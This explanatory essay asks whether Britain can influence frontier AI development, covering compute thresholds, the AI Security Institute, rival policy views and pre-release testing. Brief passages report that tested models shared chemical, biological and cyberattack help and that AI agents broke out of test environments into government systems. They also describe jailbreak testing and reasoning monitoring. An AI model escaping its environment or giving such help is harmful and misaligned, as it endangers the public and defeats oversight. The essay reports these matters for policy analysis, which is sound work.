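# Whether the UK can influence frontier AI development

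## Who builds frontier AI, and what Britain has

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. A single model can write software, prove theorems, draft contracts and work through long computer tasks with little supervision. A handful of companies build them, almost all in the United States and China, and none is British-owned. Britain has many of the researchers, a state institute that tests the models before their release, and an economy that buys AI services on a large scale. Successive governments have hoped these assets would give the country some say in how the technology develops. Whether they do is disputed, and the answer depends a good deal on what building such a model involves.

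### What it takes to build one

A model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, inside a program that turns an input into an output. To train it, the developer runs vast amounts of text, code and images through the program and adjusts the weights after each batch so that its predictions improve a little. Later stages of training reward the model for completing tasks correctly. Running the finished model for users is called inference, and it needs the same sort of chips as training. Those chips, and time on them, are usually called compute.

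Engineers measure the size of a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it takes. A common rule of thumb is six operations per weight for every token (a fragment of a word). A model with a trillion weights trained on 17 trillion tokens takes about 10^26 operations (a one followed by 26 zeros). Nvidia's H100, a chip that went on sale in 2022, performs perhaps 4 × 10^14 operations a second in real use. One such chip would need about 8,000 years. Thirty thousand of them would need a little over three months and would draw some 40 megawatts, including cooling. At around $30,000 each, the chips alone would cost close to a billion dollars.

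A single training run costs less than the hardware, because a developer uses the same chips for several models or rents them. A statement in the California Legislature's 2025 analysis of an AI bill put spending on the most advanced models at hundreds of millions of dollars. A developer also needs experienced staff. Few people have managed a training run of this size, with its hardware failures and many small decisions about data, and companies bid against each other to hire those who have.

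California's Senate Bill 53, enacted in September 2025, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any fine-tuning or reinforcement learning the developer adds later. The bill's text, recorded in AGORA's public database of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), places heavier duties on "large frontier developers", which are companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

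A company can usually tell before training whether a model will cross such a compute threshold, but the threshold is a rough measure of capability. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, came close to the best American models of the time with V3 in December 2024, and the same rule of thumb puts V3's training at around 3 × 10^24 operations, a thirtieth of the Californian figure. California's legislators expected the figure to become outdated, so they required a state department to recommend by January 2027, and every year after that, whether to revise it. The state has since moved on from disclosure towards mandatory safety standards, the subject of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). In ordinary use, a "frontier" model is still one at or near the highest level of capability anyone has reached, and the compute figure is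 a stand-in for that capability.

In late 2026 the strongest models on public sale come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Anthropic and OpenAI are based in San Francisco, and Google DeepMind belongs to Google's American parent, Alphabet. Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI also train very large models. The leading Chinese developers, among them Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, are some months behind. They publish the weights of many of their models, so anyone with enough chips can run them.

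Outside those two countries, the companies closest to qualifying as frontier developers are Mistral AI in France and Cohere in Canada. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) estimate that both fall below California's compute threshold. They use "AI middle power" for a jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer but has influence as a market, as a regional rule-maker or in international negotiations. They write that such a jurisdiction must govern models built elsewhere, "by companies it cannot license or tax".

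Britain fits the description imperfectly. Schwab and colleagues assign developers to countries by headquarters, and Google DeepMind's headquarters are in London. Britain therefore counts as a middle power only if one treats the laboratory as American because of its owner, as most people in the field do. The remark about tax is also a little strong for Britain, where several of these companies have taxable subsidiaries.

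### What Britain has

Britain's most visible asset is the foreign-owned laboratories based there. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta also have substantial AI operations in Britain. The government runs the AI Security Institute (AISI), which examines frontier models and researches their risks. The government has also paid for supercomputers at Bristol and Cambridge that academics and AISI can use.

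Britain is also the third-largest AI market, after the United States and China. A government-commissioned study counted 5,862 AI companies there in 2024, with combined revenue of £23.9 billion and some 86,000 staff. Investors put a record £2.9 billion into the specialist firms that year. The average deal was about £5.9 million, a respectable sum for a young software company but a small fraction of what one frontier training run costs.

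The best-known British firms therefore work in fields adjacent to frontier AI. Fractile and OLIX are designing AI chips. Wayve makes software for self-driving vehicles, and Synthesia generates video for business customers. Isomorphic Labs, which uses AI to look for new drugs, is based in London but belongs to Alphabet. *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy* (Cavanaugh and Singer, 2026) presents the infrastructure companies as something Britain could offer the United States and China in return for those countries' AI capabilities. It also gives a reason why nobody is likely to build a frontier developer from scratch in Britain soon, which is that industrial electricity costs three times as much there as in the United States.

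### British AI institutions since 2023

The institutions are young, and governments have often renamed or moved them. Infosecurity Magazine reported that Rishi Sunak's Conservative government launched a Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023 and soon renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce. It had £100 million in initial funding, and Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, chaired it. On 2 November 2023, at the end of the international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, Sunak made it permanent as the AI Safety Institute. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* promised that the institute would test new models before and after release.

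The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the institute's founding document, set limits that still matter by stating that the institute was not a regulator, would not certify any system as safe and would have no responsibility for decisions to release a model. The institute's purpose was to keep Britain and the rest of the world from being surprised by advances in AI. A Labour government renamed it the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle (2025), told a parliamentary committee that the new name better matched the institute's work on weapons, cyberattacks and crime. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, which announced the new name, also announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI for economic growth, so the government was by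 then seeking economic help from a company whose models it tested.

Andy Burnham became prime minister in the week of 20 July 2026 and abolished the science and technology department within days. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* moved AI strategy, public-sector AI adoption and AISI to the Cabinet Office, at the centre of government. Science went to the business department, and the Government Digital Service, which modernises online public services, went to the culture department. The Cabinet Office's Investment Security Unit, which screens takeovers on national security grounds, also moved to the business department.

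Ball (2026), in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, thought the changes had left AI policy more fragmented than any other part of the brief, and doubted how much of it the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, would oversee day to day. One consultant told Ball that no work would get done before September or October. The move did bring AISI closer to the prime minister, though.

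On 24 July Burnham set up an AI Taskforce chaired by Lord Vallance, a former government chief scientific adviser, who reports directly to the prime minister. Narayan, who now attends Cabinet, leads the unit. According to the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026), the taskforce's remit is to transform public services and unlock growth, on the model of the pandemic's Vaccine Taskforce. This is a programme for using AI and includes nothing about changing what the developers do.

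Two outsiders, Coleman and Lawrence, immediately argued in *The new AI taskforce should have one mission* that the taskforce's central job should be to secure Britain's long-term access to advanced models, and that it would have failed if it only got civil servants to use more AI. Appointments since then have tied the taskforce more closely to AISI. In August, Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026) reported that Ollie Ilott, one of AISI's founding directors, would run it. In September, the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that Leung would take that role and also become the taskforce's security adviser.

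On 30 November, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Prime Minister Burnham warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction and announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he chairs. The committee's task is to pursue the opportunities of AI while managing it safely, and it has no record to judge yet. The recent Budget had added £500 million for several purposes, including testing frontier models, AI-powered cyber defence and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. Burnham had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind that weekend. He asked AI companies to be transparent and responsible, and offered them AISI's expertise for independent evaluation of their models. Companies could decline either, because the announcement contained no power to compel them.

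### What would count as influence

Politicians use the word "influence" for at least four things, and a good deal of the disagreement about Britain comes from sliding between them.

A government might affect how a developer builds a model, including which data it trains the model on, which dangerous abilities it removes, and how well it guards the weights from theft. It might get a developer to delay a model's release or restrict the model to selected customers. It might control how AI is used on its own territory, for example through a regulator that tells banks or social media platforms what they may do with an AI system. Or it might secure reliable access to the best models for its hospitals and armed forces.

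Schwab and colleagues give the example of sexual imagery of children. The developer determines whether a model can produce it, through the training data and safety tuning. If the model can, someone can generate the material wherever the model is available. A law against possessing such images governs use but doesn't change the model. Access can also change while the model stays the same. In June 2026 the Trump administration put export controls on two Anthropic models, and Britain lost access to them for three weeks, as Coleman and Lawrence recount. Regaining access mattered a great deal to British users, but it gave Britain no say in how Anthropic trains its models.

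In the strict sense, a state influences frontier development when its actions change what a developer would otherwise build, how it would build it or when it would release it. Controlling how models are used and securing access to them fall outside that definition, but either can lead to influence. A rule about use in a large enough market may lead a company to alter the model itself, and a country with assured access has more opportunity to study a model and report its faults.

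Under the last part of the definition, Britain has influence only if the developer would otherwise have acted differently. Suppose AISI finds a way round a model's safeguards and the company closes the gap before launch. This may count as influence, but if the company's own testers would have found the same gap a few days later, or American government testers would have reported it the same week, Britain changed little except the date of the fix. If the company already knew of the weakness and meant to launch anyway, the British finding changed its decision.

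Outsiders can rarely see which of these happened, because developers seldom publish how they reached a decision. The best evidence is a developer's own account of what it changed and who prompted it, or a change that plainly cost the company money or delayed its work. Praise is much weaker evidence. The heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all welcomed the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, but doing so committed them to very little.

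A state can have influence of this kind by being useful, since a company may act on a good bug report from anybody. Leverage is harder to get, and it matters most when the developer would rather not do what the state wants. A state has leverage when it controls something that another party needs and cannot soon replace, and that the state could credibly withhold. All three conditions are necessary. A supplier has little leverage if many others supply the same thing, or if it is the only supplier but could not credibly withhold what it supplies.

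Dutch chip-making machines are the simplest case. ASML, a company near Eindhoven, is the only commercial supplier of machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, and the manufacturers of the most advanced AI chips depend on them. There is no quick substitute, because ASML and its suppliers took about two decades to make the technology work. The Dutch government can credibly threaten to withhold the machines because it has already done so. ASML needs an export licence, and since 2019 the government has not allowed it to ship any of these machines to China. Chinese chipmakers have had to use older equipment, which makes advanced chips slower and more expensive to produce, and Chinese AI developers have had fewer good chips to train on. A stage in a supply chain that few suppliers control and others cannot quickly go around is called a chokepoint. Coleman and Lawrence list the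 Netherlands beside Japan and South Korea as democracies that hold one.

The refusal also passes the counterfactual test, at least in part, because ASML had a Chinese customer and would otherwise have delivered. But American officials had pressed the Dutch government to block the sale, and Washington can also restrict where the machines go because they contain American components. Some of the influence on Chinese AI was therefore American, even though the Dutch government controlled the licence.

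The same machines would give the Dutch much less leverage over the United States. If the Dutch government cut off American chipmakers, ASML would lose some of its best customers and risk its supply of American parts, and the Netherlands would be in a dispute with the ally it relies on for defence, so few people in Washington would believe the threat. Leverage therefore has to be assessed against a particular party, and for Britain that party is usually American. Using leverage also has drawbacks even when it works, since the ban gave China a strong reason to pay for machines of its own. Licensing gives the Dutch a veto over sales, which can slow a Chinese developer down but gives them no say in how that developer trains or tests its models.

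## Four views of how much Britain can influence

Britain controls nothing as hard to replace as ASML's chipmaking machines, and people who have studied its position disagree about what else could give it influence over frontier AI. Some rely on AISI's expertise. Others want Britain to make or host things that American companies would not want to lose. A third group wants Parliament to pass laws that bind the developers. Sceptics think no middle power will have much say over frontier models and that Britain should spend its effort elsewhere. Few people hold only one of these views. Liz Kendall, technology secretary in the first half of 2026, argued for the first two in the same speech.

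### Expertise earns a say

The case for expertise is that developers and other governments will listen to Britain, even if it owns no developer and passes no law, because AISI is one of the few organisations outside the companies that can find out what a new model can do. Developers and governments both need to know this before criminals or hostile states get hold of the model, so developers have a reason to give AISI early access. AISI can then report faults while there is still time to fix them. Its findings also reach other governments, most of which have few testers of their own and tend to rely on whoever has done the work.

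Supporters point to Mythos, an Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding security flaws in software. According to Cavanaugh and Singer, AISI was the only body outside the United States to get early access to it, which they attribute to trust. In *Rebuilding Britain for the new world*, a speech to a London defence think tank, Kendall (2026) said that AISI had tested and verified Anthropic's claims about the model and that people around the world had taken notice. Anthropic also benefited, because a government institute's confirmation is more credible than a company's claims about its own product.

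Scientific advice works more slowly. AISI brought together over 100 experts to write the *International AI Safety Report*, and more than thirty governments nominated its advisory panel. Cavanaugh and Singer believe Britain shaped the science of advanced AI in this way. Officials drafting rules in Washington or Brussels may well start from this British-commissioned description of the risks. Britain also chairs the international network of AI security institutes, which Kendall promised would publish best practice on evaluating models. If other institutes adopt methods developed in London, Britain will partly shape how models are tested elsewhere.

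Britain lacks capital, but it can gain this kind of influence without it. Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) credits AISI with giving the country "international standing that capital cannot buy". Cavanaugh and Singer add that firms that check AI systems for customers have grown up around the institute and employ more than 12,500 people.

Prime Minister Burnham made the newest version of the case on 30 November to the Liaison Committee, where the chairs of the Commons committees question the prime minister (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). He called AISI "a global asset" and read from a letter it had sent the day before. In it, AISI warned that AI companies now use AI to build their next models, and that capabilities could advance faster than anyone's ability to oversee and control them. By Burnham's account, this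 letter and conversations with the companies prompted the announcement, so AISI's advice had at least influenced its own government.

Burnham saw Britain's role as bringing others together during its 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, and did not claim that Britain alone had the answers. One of Burnham's four proposed principles was that independent experts should check how developers manage risk, perhaps from inside the laboratories. According to the Prime Minister's Office, AISI will publish proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami. Burnham also offered AISI's help to other governments.

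People who hold this view have a reason to be wary of compulsion. Companies show AISI their unreleased models voluntarily, and they might show it less if its findings could lead to a fine. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes AISI as keeping Britain in touch with the United States and China while having to act carefully as calls for regulation grow.

### Assets come first

Coleman and Lawrence think highly of AISI and call safety capability Britain's main strategic leverage, but they worry that the American government can override a company's goodwill. June's export controls cut off AISI and other foreign users from Anthropic's models, even though AISI had a good reputation with the company.

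Coleman and Lawrence argue that Britain will need frontier AI for cyber defence, public services and much of its economy. In their view, Washington can withdraw it at a few hours' notice, and will hesitate only if doing so would hurt American companies or interests. They conclude that Britain should have things whose loss would hurt both. They want the AI Taskforce to secure guaranteed access by the end of this parliament. They also want enough computing capacity under British control to keep critical services running if the guarantee fails.

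On this view, AISI's skill gives Britain influence when it produces something others need. Coleman and Lawrence's best example is verification. If the United States and China agreed to slow AI development, each would want to know that the other was not secretly training new models or hiding chips. Coleman and Lawrence compare the equipment for checking this to a speed camera. They want AISI to lead the work and the government to buy hardware from companies such as Amodo in Sheffield. If the two powers needed British equipment to police their agreement, they would find it hard to leave Britain out.

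In *We're Going To Need A Bigger Stick*, Keegan McBride, director of science and technology at the Tony Blair Institute, makes a similar case to Martin (2026). McBride accepts that nobody can go it alone in AI. He argues that Britain's talent, universities and start-ups are valuable but "not enough", and that the country must also "build critical technologies that others depend on". One reason talent may not be enough, given in Martin's article, is that foreign companies buy the results, as Google did with DeepMind.

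Henry Farrell, a political scientist who studies how the United States uses its hold over financial and technological networks, told Martin that smaller countries should find alternative suppliers where they can and think about their "counter leverage", meaning something to push back with when a larger power applies pressure. As an example of such pressure, Martin recalls that officials at the International Criminal Court lost their email accounts and had their bank accounts frozen after President Trump imposed sanctions on the court in 2025.

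Kendall said in April that a country that wants leverage must be "a keystone in the global tech architecture – an indispensable partner". She proposed backing British companies in fields where they are already strong and investing jointly with other middle powers. She insisted that none of this would weaken the relationship with the United States. Her approach suits a government that wants to avoid a quarrel with Washington, because an indispensable partner seldom has to threaten anybody. *Liz Kendall's speech to London Tech Week* repeated the argument in June, a few days before the export controls.

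A single asset may be too fragile a source of influence. Even ASML gives the Netherlands little leverage over Washington, so guywj, in *The Future's Not Set*, wants middle powers to bargain together. The Netherlands would bring its chip-making machines, South Korea its memory chips, Japan its semiconductor equipment, and Canada and Norway their energy. Britain would contribute talent and security expertise. guywj concedes that Washington might pick off the members one by one, but points out that the countries would lose little by trying.

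Most of these writers want leverage to secure access. In February 2026, Chatham House described the aim as "informed dependence", in which a country relies on a superpower under written terms and keeps a way out.

Forethought, a research organisation, goes further and proposes that middle powers keep as much economic and military leverage as they can while AI advances. They would use that leverage to insist that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, refuse to help the United States or China disempower them. A developer could meet that demand only by changing how it trains the model.

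### "An AI maker, not an AI taker"

One version of the assets argument holds that Britain needs its own frontier companies. It entered official policy through the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), which Matt Clifford, a technology investor, wrote at ministers' request. Clifford expected AI to be a dominant factor in economic performance and national security by 2029 if progress continued at its recent pace. He argued that the people and countries that decide how AI systems operate and what values they reflect would then have enormous influence over everyone else's lives. He concluded that Britain should be "an AI maker, not an AI taker", with national champions at critical layers of the industry. These companies would bring Britain money and "influence on future AI's values, safety and governance".

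Clifford did not expect private investors to fund a new challenger on their own, because existing companies already had a lead. His model was Japan and Singapore in the 1960s, where state agencies steered investment into chosen industries. A new unit, UK Sovereign AI, would offer companies capital, computing sites, valuable public data, help bringing in staff from abroad and close work with the security services. In exchange, it would get an economic stake and some influence over how frontier AI is governed. The unit could make these deals with established frontier developers as well as new British ones.

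Clifford called this an asymmetric bet. If AI progress slowed, the spending on infrastructure and skills would still pay off. If progress continued and Britain had no stake, foreigners would take all the important decisions. Keir Starmer's government backed all fifty of the plan's recommendations, and Kendall launched Sovereign AI in April 2026 with £500 million to invest.

Within weeks, the Center for Data Innovation, a technology-policy think tank, replied with *Why The Pursuit of Sovereign AI is Not the Right Call*. Bhatti had no objection to Britain being competitive in AI, but she argued that the reason given rested on the mistaken beliefs that building frontier models automatically brings influence over how the world governs AI, and that a country must build them to take part in the discussion.

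Bhatti answered the first by arguing that regulators, standards bodies, professional associations, universities and international institutions help write the rules alongside companies. She answered the second by citing the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's privacy law, which companies around the world follow because they want European customers. By her count the EU had only two globally competitive AI companies, yet it had passed an AI law that affected everyone. Bhatti considers the EU's influence harmful, so she had no motive to exaggerate it. Her British example was the network of AI safety institutes, which Britain helped to shape despite producing comparatively little AI.

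She also disliked the principle that only countries that build frontier AI may set its rules, because it leaves most of the world with no voice. She thought Britain would do better to adopt AI early and speak from experience of managing it.

Bhatti and Clifford are partly discussing different things. Bhatti writes about governance, the rules under which companies operate. Clifford's plan also promises influence over values and safety, much of which depends on choices a company makes while training its models. Someone could accept everything Bhatti says about rules and still believe that a British-owned developer would give Britain a say in those choices.

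### Law comes first

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation of "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". In September 2025, PoliticsHome's *Labour must deliver its promised AI Bill* complained that ministers had produced neither a bill nor the consultation they had said would come shortly. In a written reply reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*, the government said that it was strengthening existing regulators, that AISI was improving its understanding of the risks, and that it would act further if the evidence required it.

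Advocates of a law object that voluntary cooperation leaves the decision with the company. If AISI finds a serious fault, the developer can fix it or launch anyway. The developer can also stop sharing its models, and no British authority could make it resume. Advocates accept that cooperation works while the company and the public want the same thing, but they want a law for when those interests conflict, for instance when a fix would delay a profitable launch.

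A Commons committee with Labour, Conservative and Liberal Democrat members took up this argument in November 2026. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps, including the lack of any statutory power to obtain access to a model and the lack of any power to stop one. The committee also argues that Britain will gain from AI only if people use it widely, and that people will not use what they do not trust. Recent incidents, in which AI agents broke out of test environments and got into government systems, have damaged that trust. On this argument, rules would help adoption, whereas critics of regulation usually expect them to hinder it.

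Liam Byrne, who chairs the committee, pressed Burnham at the Liaison Committee on whether the companies would go along with the prime minister's principles. Byrne said Anthropic had recently redacted much of what an outside evaluator had published about its safety work. Burnham replied that people in the industry had told him intervention was needed.

Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer, had by then been asking for legislation for three years. In *Parliamentary One Pager AI Bill*, Holmes (2026) wrote that a "wait and see, voluntary" approach "can no longer be accepted". He wants a statutory AI Authority to coordinate existing regulators, find the gaps between them and watch for risks to the whole system. In *The urgent need for UK AI legislation now*, he cites the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, for the finding that 89 per cent of the public support an independent regulator.

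Holmes also sees law as a way to gain influence abroad. "It is time to legislate and to lead", he told the Lords in March 2024, in a speech that Centre Think Tank's *AI leadership requires legislation* (2025) cites. Other countries can copy a statute that works much more easily than they could copy the trust between AISI and a particular company.

Holmes's authority would deal largely with how people use AI in Britain, whereas other campaigners want to regulate the models themselves. Ritchie, in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, wants compulsory testing before release, and complains that Britain has stronger safety standards for sandwiches. Most frontier developers have already accepted voluntary principles agreed in Seoul, and Ritchie thinks these could largely serve as the rules. The companies would find it awkward to object, because Parliament would be requiring what they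 had already said they would do. MPs made a similar request in a debate in December 2025 (Parallel Parliament, 2025).

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, would go further and prohibit the development of superintelligence. His bill would also have Britain lead talks on an international agreement, according to MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026), so its supporters do not assume that a British ban would be enough. More than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to back the bill, but the government refused, according to Stan's *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (2026). Kendall had already given one reason for resisting such demands in her April speech, when she called a pause in AI a "double betrayal" of British talent and interests because other nations would carry on and exploit the technology to Britain's disadvantage.

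### The sceptical view

Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and a colleague of Singer's, doubts that any of this will affect frontier development much. *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, from January 2026, is addressed to AI safety campaigners, who had spent years trying to influence American and Chinese developers through middle powers. Leicht says this approach was "always a long shot" and is now harmful.

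Leicht thinks that setting conditions for selling AI in a domestic market differs little in practice from regulating foreign developers, though a government can say it is doing only the first. A company will not develop a wholly separate product for each market, so a condition strict enough to matter changes what it builds for everyone. This is an example of the Brussels effect, in which one jurisdiction's rules spread abroad because companies find it cheaper to follow them everywhere. Leicht objects that companies can now try to escape such rules by asking the American government to intervene.

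Leicht's test case is the EU's AI Act, which the EU has repeatedly delayed enforcing. He thinks well of the safety chapter in the act's code of practice for developers of general-purpose models. But he expects any developer that finds a requirement burdensome to fight it with its own economic weight and the US government's help. The act does require companies to disclose more about safety, but Leicht doubts that this adds enough to what California's SB 53 already requires to have been worth the effort.

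He also thinks the method becomes less effective each time it is used, and writes that the "heyday of governing the US from outside its borders is over". The EU's privacy law succeeded because mid-level officials settled the details while few politicians were watching, and companies had adapted to it before serious opposition formed. Opposition forms sooner with each new law. AI is now a prominent issue in American politics, and the administration watches closely for foreign rules that bind American technology companies. Leicht does not expect a Democratic president to welcome such rules either.

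He thinks international agreements would not work either, because the United Nations cannot make a major power do what it does not want to do. Threats might work for the few countries that hold part of the chip supply chain, but he calls using that leverage "economically suicidal". He credits one paper by the AI company Conjecture and the campaign group ControlAI, which drafted Sobel's bill, with being honest about what coercion would take. As he describes it, middle powers would have to threaten to sabotage an ally's critical digital infrastructure, and he cannot imagine their governments agreeing to that.

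Trying and failing can also do harm. A government that uses its bargaining power to seek conditions for frontier models can't use it for its own country's needs. The attempt can also help opponents of safety rules in the United States dismiss them as "European-style". Leicht argues that middle powers should instead work on what they control: defences against criminals who use AI, the effect of AI on their workers, and reliable access to the best models.

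In *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, Leicht describes what he fears will happen otherwise. The title adapts a San Francisco worry about a "permanent underclass" of people whom AI leaves behind for good. Leicht assumes that AI progress continues, that American developers take most of the gains, and that AI comes to dominate economic life and competition between states. Americans would have some protection because they elect a government that can tax or restrain the developers, but citizens of the 193 countries without a frontier developer would lack that protection.

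Those countries would face the risks regardless, since criminals and foreign competitors can use AI that someone else has built. The benefits depend on access, and Leicht sees three reasons for the United States to ration it. Rivals can copy a model by training their own on its answers, criminals can misuse it, and there may not be enough chips for everybody. AISI was able to test Mythos, but Anthropic's first list of organisations allowed to use the model for their own defence included no company or government outside the United States. By late May a few American companies had a two-month head start. Leicht worries that delays like this will compound as models become more useful for research and business.

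People on the periphery would live comfortably by present standards, and their incomes would keep rising, though far more slowly than at the centre. But they would lose any influence over the countries that build and use AI well.

Leicht thinks trying to be self-sufficient is the most likely way to end up there. A government that shields its own AI companies leaves the rest of its economy using worse AI. Other industries then fall behind foreign rivals and need protection too. Taiwan and South Korea sheltered their industries and later returned to world markets, but unlike Europe's ageing economies, they were growing faster than the countries they had to catch up with.

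Leicht's alternative begins with access, which a country might obtain by hosting data centres. The country then needs a labour market that lets workers change jobs without ruin, as in Denmark, and a role in some part of the economy that AI makes more valuable, such as chip equipment. Medicine is another example. Leicht said in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that somebody still has to test and manufacture any new medicines that AI designs.

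Leicht and the American analyst Dean Ball (2026) argue in *The Race Worth Winning* that Britain and similar countries can even lead in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. Sceptics disagree about how good the imported models need to be. *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race*, a commentary from the defence think tank RUSI, argues that models nearly as good as the best are enough for the great majority of uses. In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht makes an exception for defence, where a country needs AI as good as its adversaries have.

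The export controls of June 2026 made Leicht doubt his own position. In *The Moonshot*, Leicht (2026) wrote about the idea of middle powers building their own frontier developer: "I think we sceptics have dismissed that future too readily". If the best models matter as much as he fears, and Washington is as unpredictable as it had just appeared, only a frontier developer of its own would make a country safe.

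Leicht puts the cost at roughly $500 billion over four years, including some three million advanced chips and the five or six gigawatts of power to run them. Only a coalition could pay for it or withstand American pressure to stop. Britain could bring technical talent and a capable state, but Leicht doubts it would join, because it relies on the United States for security and Washington could offer it an exemption from export controls. He still regards access deals and mutual dependence as the best option, and says readers may take the essay either as a plan or as proof that such a plan cannot work.

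Leicht has never ruled out influence altogether. In March, he considered in *Can You Poach A Frontier Lab?* whether allies could gain some leverage by offering better conditions to developers unhappy with Washington. In the January essay, he allows that middle powers might one day affect frontier development again if they first grow strong by pursuing their own interests.

### Where the four views part

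Much of the disagreement turns on seven questions of fact:

- Has AISI's testing led developers to change models that they would otherwise have released as they were?
- Can a developer keep its promises to Britain when the American government wants to restrict a model?
- Would the laboratories in London lose enough by leaving to give the British government a hold over their owners?
- Do American developers need British sites and electricity badly enough to guarantee access in return?
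- Does any British company outside language models make something that frontier developers need and could not soon get elsewhere?
- Would a developer based abroad change a model to comply with British law, or would it leave the market or turn to Washington for help?
- Would the United States and China accept limits on their own developers in an agreement that Britain had convened?

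## Does testing models give Britain a say in how they are built?

No British law requires a developer to show AISI a model. Before a release, the company decides whether to offer AISI access, how far ahead, and in what form. AISI's staff normally get remote access to a near-final version on the company's own machines, without receiving the weights.

How much testers can learn depends on which version of a model they are given. Developers train their public models to refuse dangerous requests, and they add separate programs, called classifiers, that block inputs and outputs that look harmful. Someone who tests only the public version learns how well these safeguards hold, but not what the model could do without them. AISI therefore asks for versions with some of the safeguards switched off, and companies that trust it have agreed.

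Some of AISI's tests measure whether a model can break into a computer network, give real help to someone making a biological weapon, or slip out of its operators' control. In other tests, staff try to get past the model's safeguards, looking especially for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on nearly any forbidden request. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that AISI had got AI systems to share instructions for chemical and biological weapons and to plan and carry out cyberattacks.

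AISI reports its findings to the developer and suggests fixes. It also briefs the national security agencies and the National Cyber Security Centre, which advises British organisations on protecting their computers, and it publishes part of its work. The developer may summarise the results in a system card, a document on a model's abilities and risks that companies usually issue at release. The developer can fix the fault, restrict the model, postpone the launch or release the model unchanged. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told MPs on 8 July, "We cannot stop those models" (Business and Trade Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026).

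AISI's access to models has improved. Rowe's *MPs on AI* reports that in 2024 a Commons committee found some developers had not let AISI test their models before release, despite what they had agreed at Bletchley Park, and wanted the government to name them. Two years later Narayan told MPs that AISI had evaluated all the recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, and that no other country except the United States had such access. Parliament had passed no law on this in the meantime. Narayan said the state had hired people good enough for the companies to want to work with them.

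However, Narayan's list did not include Meta or SpaceXAI, and Chinese companies that publish their weights don't have to give AISI access before release. Like anyone else, AISI can download and test these models after release, but by then the developer cannot recall the copies.

How long AISI gets with each model and whether it sees the version that goes on sale matter more than how many models it tests. Ministers gave that number as "over 30" in October 2025 and again in April 2026, according to written answers collected by Parallel Parliament. Charlie Maynard, a Liberal Democrat MP, told Narayan that AISI had been unable to verify the final safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and that it had only interim results for Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because the testing window had been compressed. Narayan disputed that AISI had failed to evaluate the models and offered to send the committee the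 details. Both could be right, since AISI may have completed its capability tests without having time to check the exact configuration that customers received.

### Staff, money and agreements

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research unit inside the Cabinet Office with no legal existence of its own, so ministers could shrink, redirect or close it without asking Parliament. In 2025 it had a budget of about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, some of whom had come from the companies whose models it tests. AISI says its grants to outside researchers total more than £15 million. Its budget is small compared with the cost of training a frontier model but large for a public body of this kind. The Cabinet Office calls it the best-funded institute of its type in the world, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*.

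The £500 million in the recent Budget came on top of £200 million at the last Spending Review. The Prime Minister's Office did not say how much of it would go to AISI.

The institute may be constrained less by money than by a shortage of staff. Jade Leung, who helped set it up, gave up her full-time post as its chief technology officer at the end of September, a few weeks after Ollie Ilott moved to the AI Taskforce. Anyone able to run these tests could earn far more at one of the companies. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee named access to talent and voluntary cooperation as the two things that had made AISI's work possible.

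The cooperation rests partly on memoranda of understanding, which are statements of intent with no legal force. The government signed one with Anthropic in February 2025, mainly about public services and economic growth. It signed another with OpenAI in July 2025, which included a commitment to share more technical information with AISI. In December 2025 Google DeepMind agreed to joint safety research with the institute, including work on how to monitor a model's reasoning for signs of trouble. If any of these companies stopped sending AISI its models, the government could not sue.

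### What AISI found in 2026

The AI Security Institute's best-known evaluation is of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two sets of tests. In the first, called capture-the-flag challenges, a model has to find and exploit a weakness in a computer system to retrieve a hidden piece of data. No model could complete the expert-level challenges before April 2025, but Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73 per cent of the time.

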